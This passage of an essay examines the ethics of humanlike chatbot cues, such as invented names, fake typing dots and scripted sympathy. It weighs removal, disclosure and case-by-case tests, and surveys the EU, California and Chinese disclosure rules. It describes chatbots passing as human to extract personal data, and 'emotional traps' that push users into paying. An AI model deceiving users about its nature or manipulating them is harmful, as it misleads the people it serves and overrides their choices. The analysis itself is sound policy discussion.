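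The harm from a mistaken belief about a chatbot depends on what the belief leads people to do. The most serious cases involve people who think they are talking to a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen warns that people would like to use bots to get others to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. Someone who would never give a program their social security number might do so if they mistook it for a friendly stranger.

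With a disclosed chatbot, the most likely harm is that an expression of concern leads users to rely on advice they should have checked. There is less evidence for this than one might expect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models make more mistakes, but that doesn't show this harm, because users would have received the wrong answers whether or not they believed the concern was real. To show it, an experiment would have to give users the same wrong advice, vary the concern expressed with it, and record who follows the advice.

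Critics can also say that deception wrongs people even when it doesn't harm them, because it takes away their chance to decide for themselves. Researchers accept a similar view. Kleinert and colleagues had an ethics committee's approval to deceive participants, and had to email them afterwards to explain who had really written the answers. The furniture shop never tells its customers that nobody was typing. On this version of the argument, what matters is whether the customer would object if she found out, and most people would probably object far more to an invented human than to a typing indicator.

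### Three positions

*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 papers on the ethics of humanlike chatbots that run on language models. Most focused on risks such as deception, overreliance and exploitative relationships. Others argued that a humanlike manner can support autonomy, well-being and inclusion, for example by helping users who find formal interfaces intimidating. Few of the papers linked effects observed in experiments to concrete design advice, so the positions below rest more on argument than on data.

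Some critics would drop humanlike cues altogether. This proposal is simple, and it addresses the problem that companies gain from engagement while users bear much of the harm. Jones and Bergen borrow the term "counterfeit people" for systems that pass as human, and point out that counterfeit money makes real money less valuable. The comparison supports objections to undisclosed AI, but not to a labelled chatbot that says "Good morning". It is also unclear what dropping the cues would mean for a language model, whose ordinary sentences already resemble a person's. A ban that covered jokes would remove something that conveys little false information.

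A second position is to keep the cues and disclose the AI. This corrects the most dangerous false belief and still lets people enjoy the cues. Disclosure does reduce closeness somewhat, which could matter in therapy or care. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that in healthcare a person should introduce the AI and explain why the service uses it. But people who read "You are talking to an AI" still don't learn that the reply was ready four seconds ago, or that Jamie can't issue refunds. The warning that Crolic and colleagues gave angry customers seems more useful, because it also included advice not to expect too much.

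The remaining option is to decide case by case. Ferrario and colleagues leave open whether humanlike design is harmless, risky in some contexts or an opportunity, and warn against treating it as one uniform phenomenon. A reasonable test is whether the cue would still work if the user knew how the designer had produced it. The joke passes, and so do the dots while the model is working. If the reply is already ready, the dots fail because they would look like a pointless delay. "I feel awful" probably fails for many users, while a sentence that addresses the customer's problem passes.

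This test seems the best of the three, provided that disclosure is always required as a minimum. The main objection is that companies would apply the test to themselves and have reasons to be lenient. A shop could reduce this problem by showing customers how the cue works and asking whether they mind.

### What users say they want

Studies of users' preferences conflict, so they don't settle the matter. Most people in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study wanted a more humanlike chatbot. But Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a study by researchers in Singapore in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 talked to Ami Chat, a companion that runs on a language model. Those who found it more humanlike were less inclined to use it. People were more inclined to use it if it seemed authentic and if talking to it felt reciprocal, like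 a conversation with a friend.

Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, concluded that people may want chatbots that interact well but not ones that pretend to be people. This fits the distinction between responsiveness and lifelikeness, since the researchers' idea of authenticity included whether the replies felt responsive. But the evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not compare a more humanlike Ami with a less humanlike one. Authenticity, closeness and human-likeness also overlap. If the researchers estimated their effects together, the negative result is for human-likeness after accounting for the other two, and it is hard to picture what that would be. Ami also had a voice and a cartoon face, so the result may not apply to text-only chatbots.

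The questions in the two studies also covered different things. Someone who says she wants a more humanlike chatbot may mean one that understands her better, not one with a convincing life story. Researchers would learn more by asking people about particular cues, then asking again after explaining how each one works.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to inform users when they are interacting directly with an AI system, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, which includes changes made up to 27 July 2026. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (20 July 2026). The provider is roughly the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, so the duty doesn't automatically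 fall on every shop that uses a chatbot.

The disclosure requirement has an exception when it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI. Under the wording reproduced in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, this must be obvious to somebody who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Turing tests suggest that providers shouldn't rely on the conversation itself to make it obvious, since attentive judges couldn't tell after 15 minutes. A page headed "Chat with our AI assistant" is a better basis for the exception than stiff wording in the chatbot's replies.

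The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the aim as reducing "the risk of deception and manipulation". But the transparency duty concerns only one false belief, that the user is talking to a person. It doesn't require a labelled chatbot to drop its first name or fake typing indicator, or to stop saying "I feel awful".

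California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers a narrower group of systems, those that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose the AI regardless and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to the furniture shop.

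The repeated reminders make sense if people can know they are talking to a chatbot and stop thinking about it, which is close to what Reeves and Nass claimed about social responses to computers. But most conversations would end before a three-hourly reminder appeared, and the labelling experiments tested only a single notice at the start.

The Cyberspace Administration's first draft of China's rules on humanlike AI interaction, from December 2025, went further. It required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI, to remind them again if they showed signs of dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited setting "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. That prohibition could apply even when users know the chatbot is an AI. An expression of concern that persuades a lonely user to keep paying for a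 subscription might violate it, while the same words about a missing door almost certainly wouldn't.
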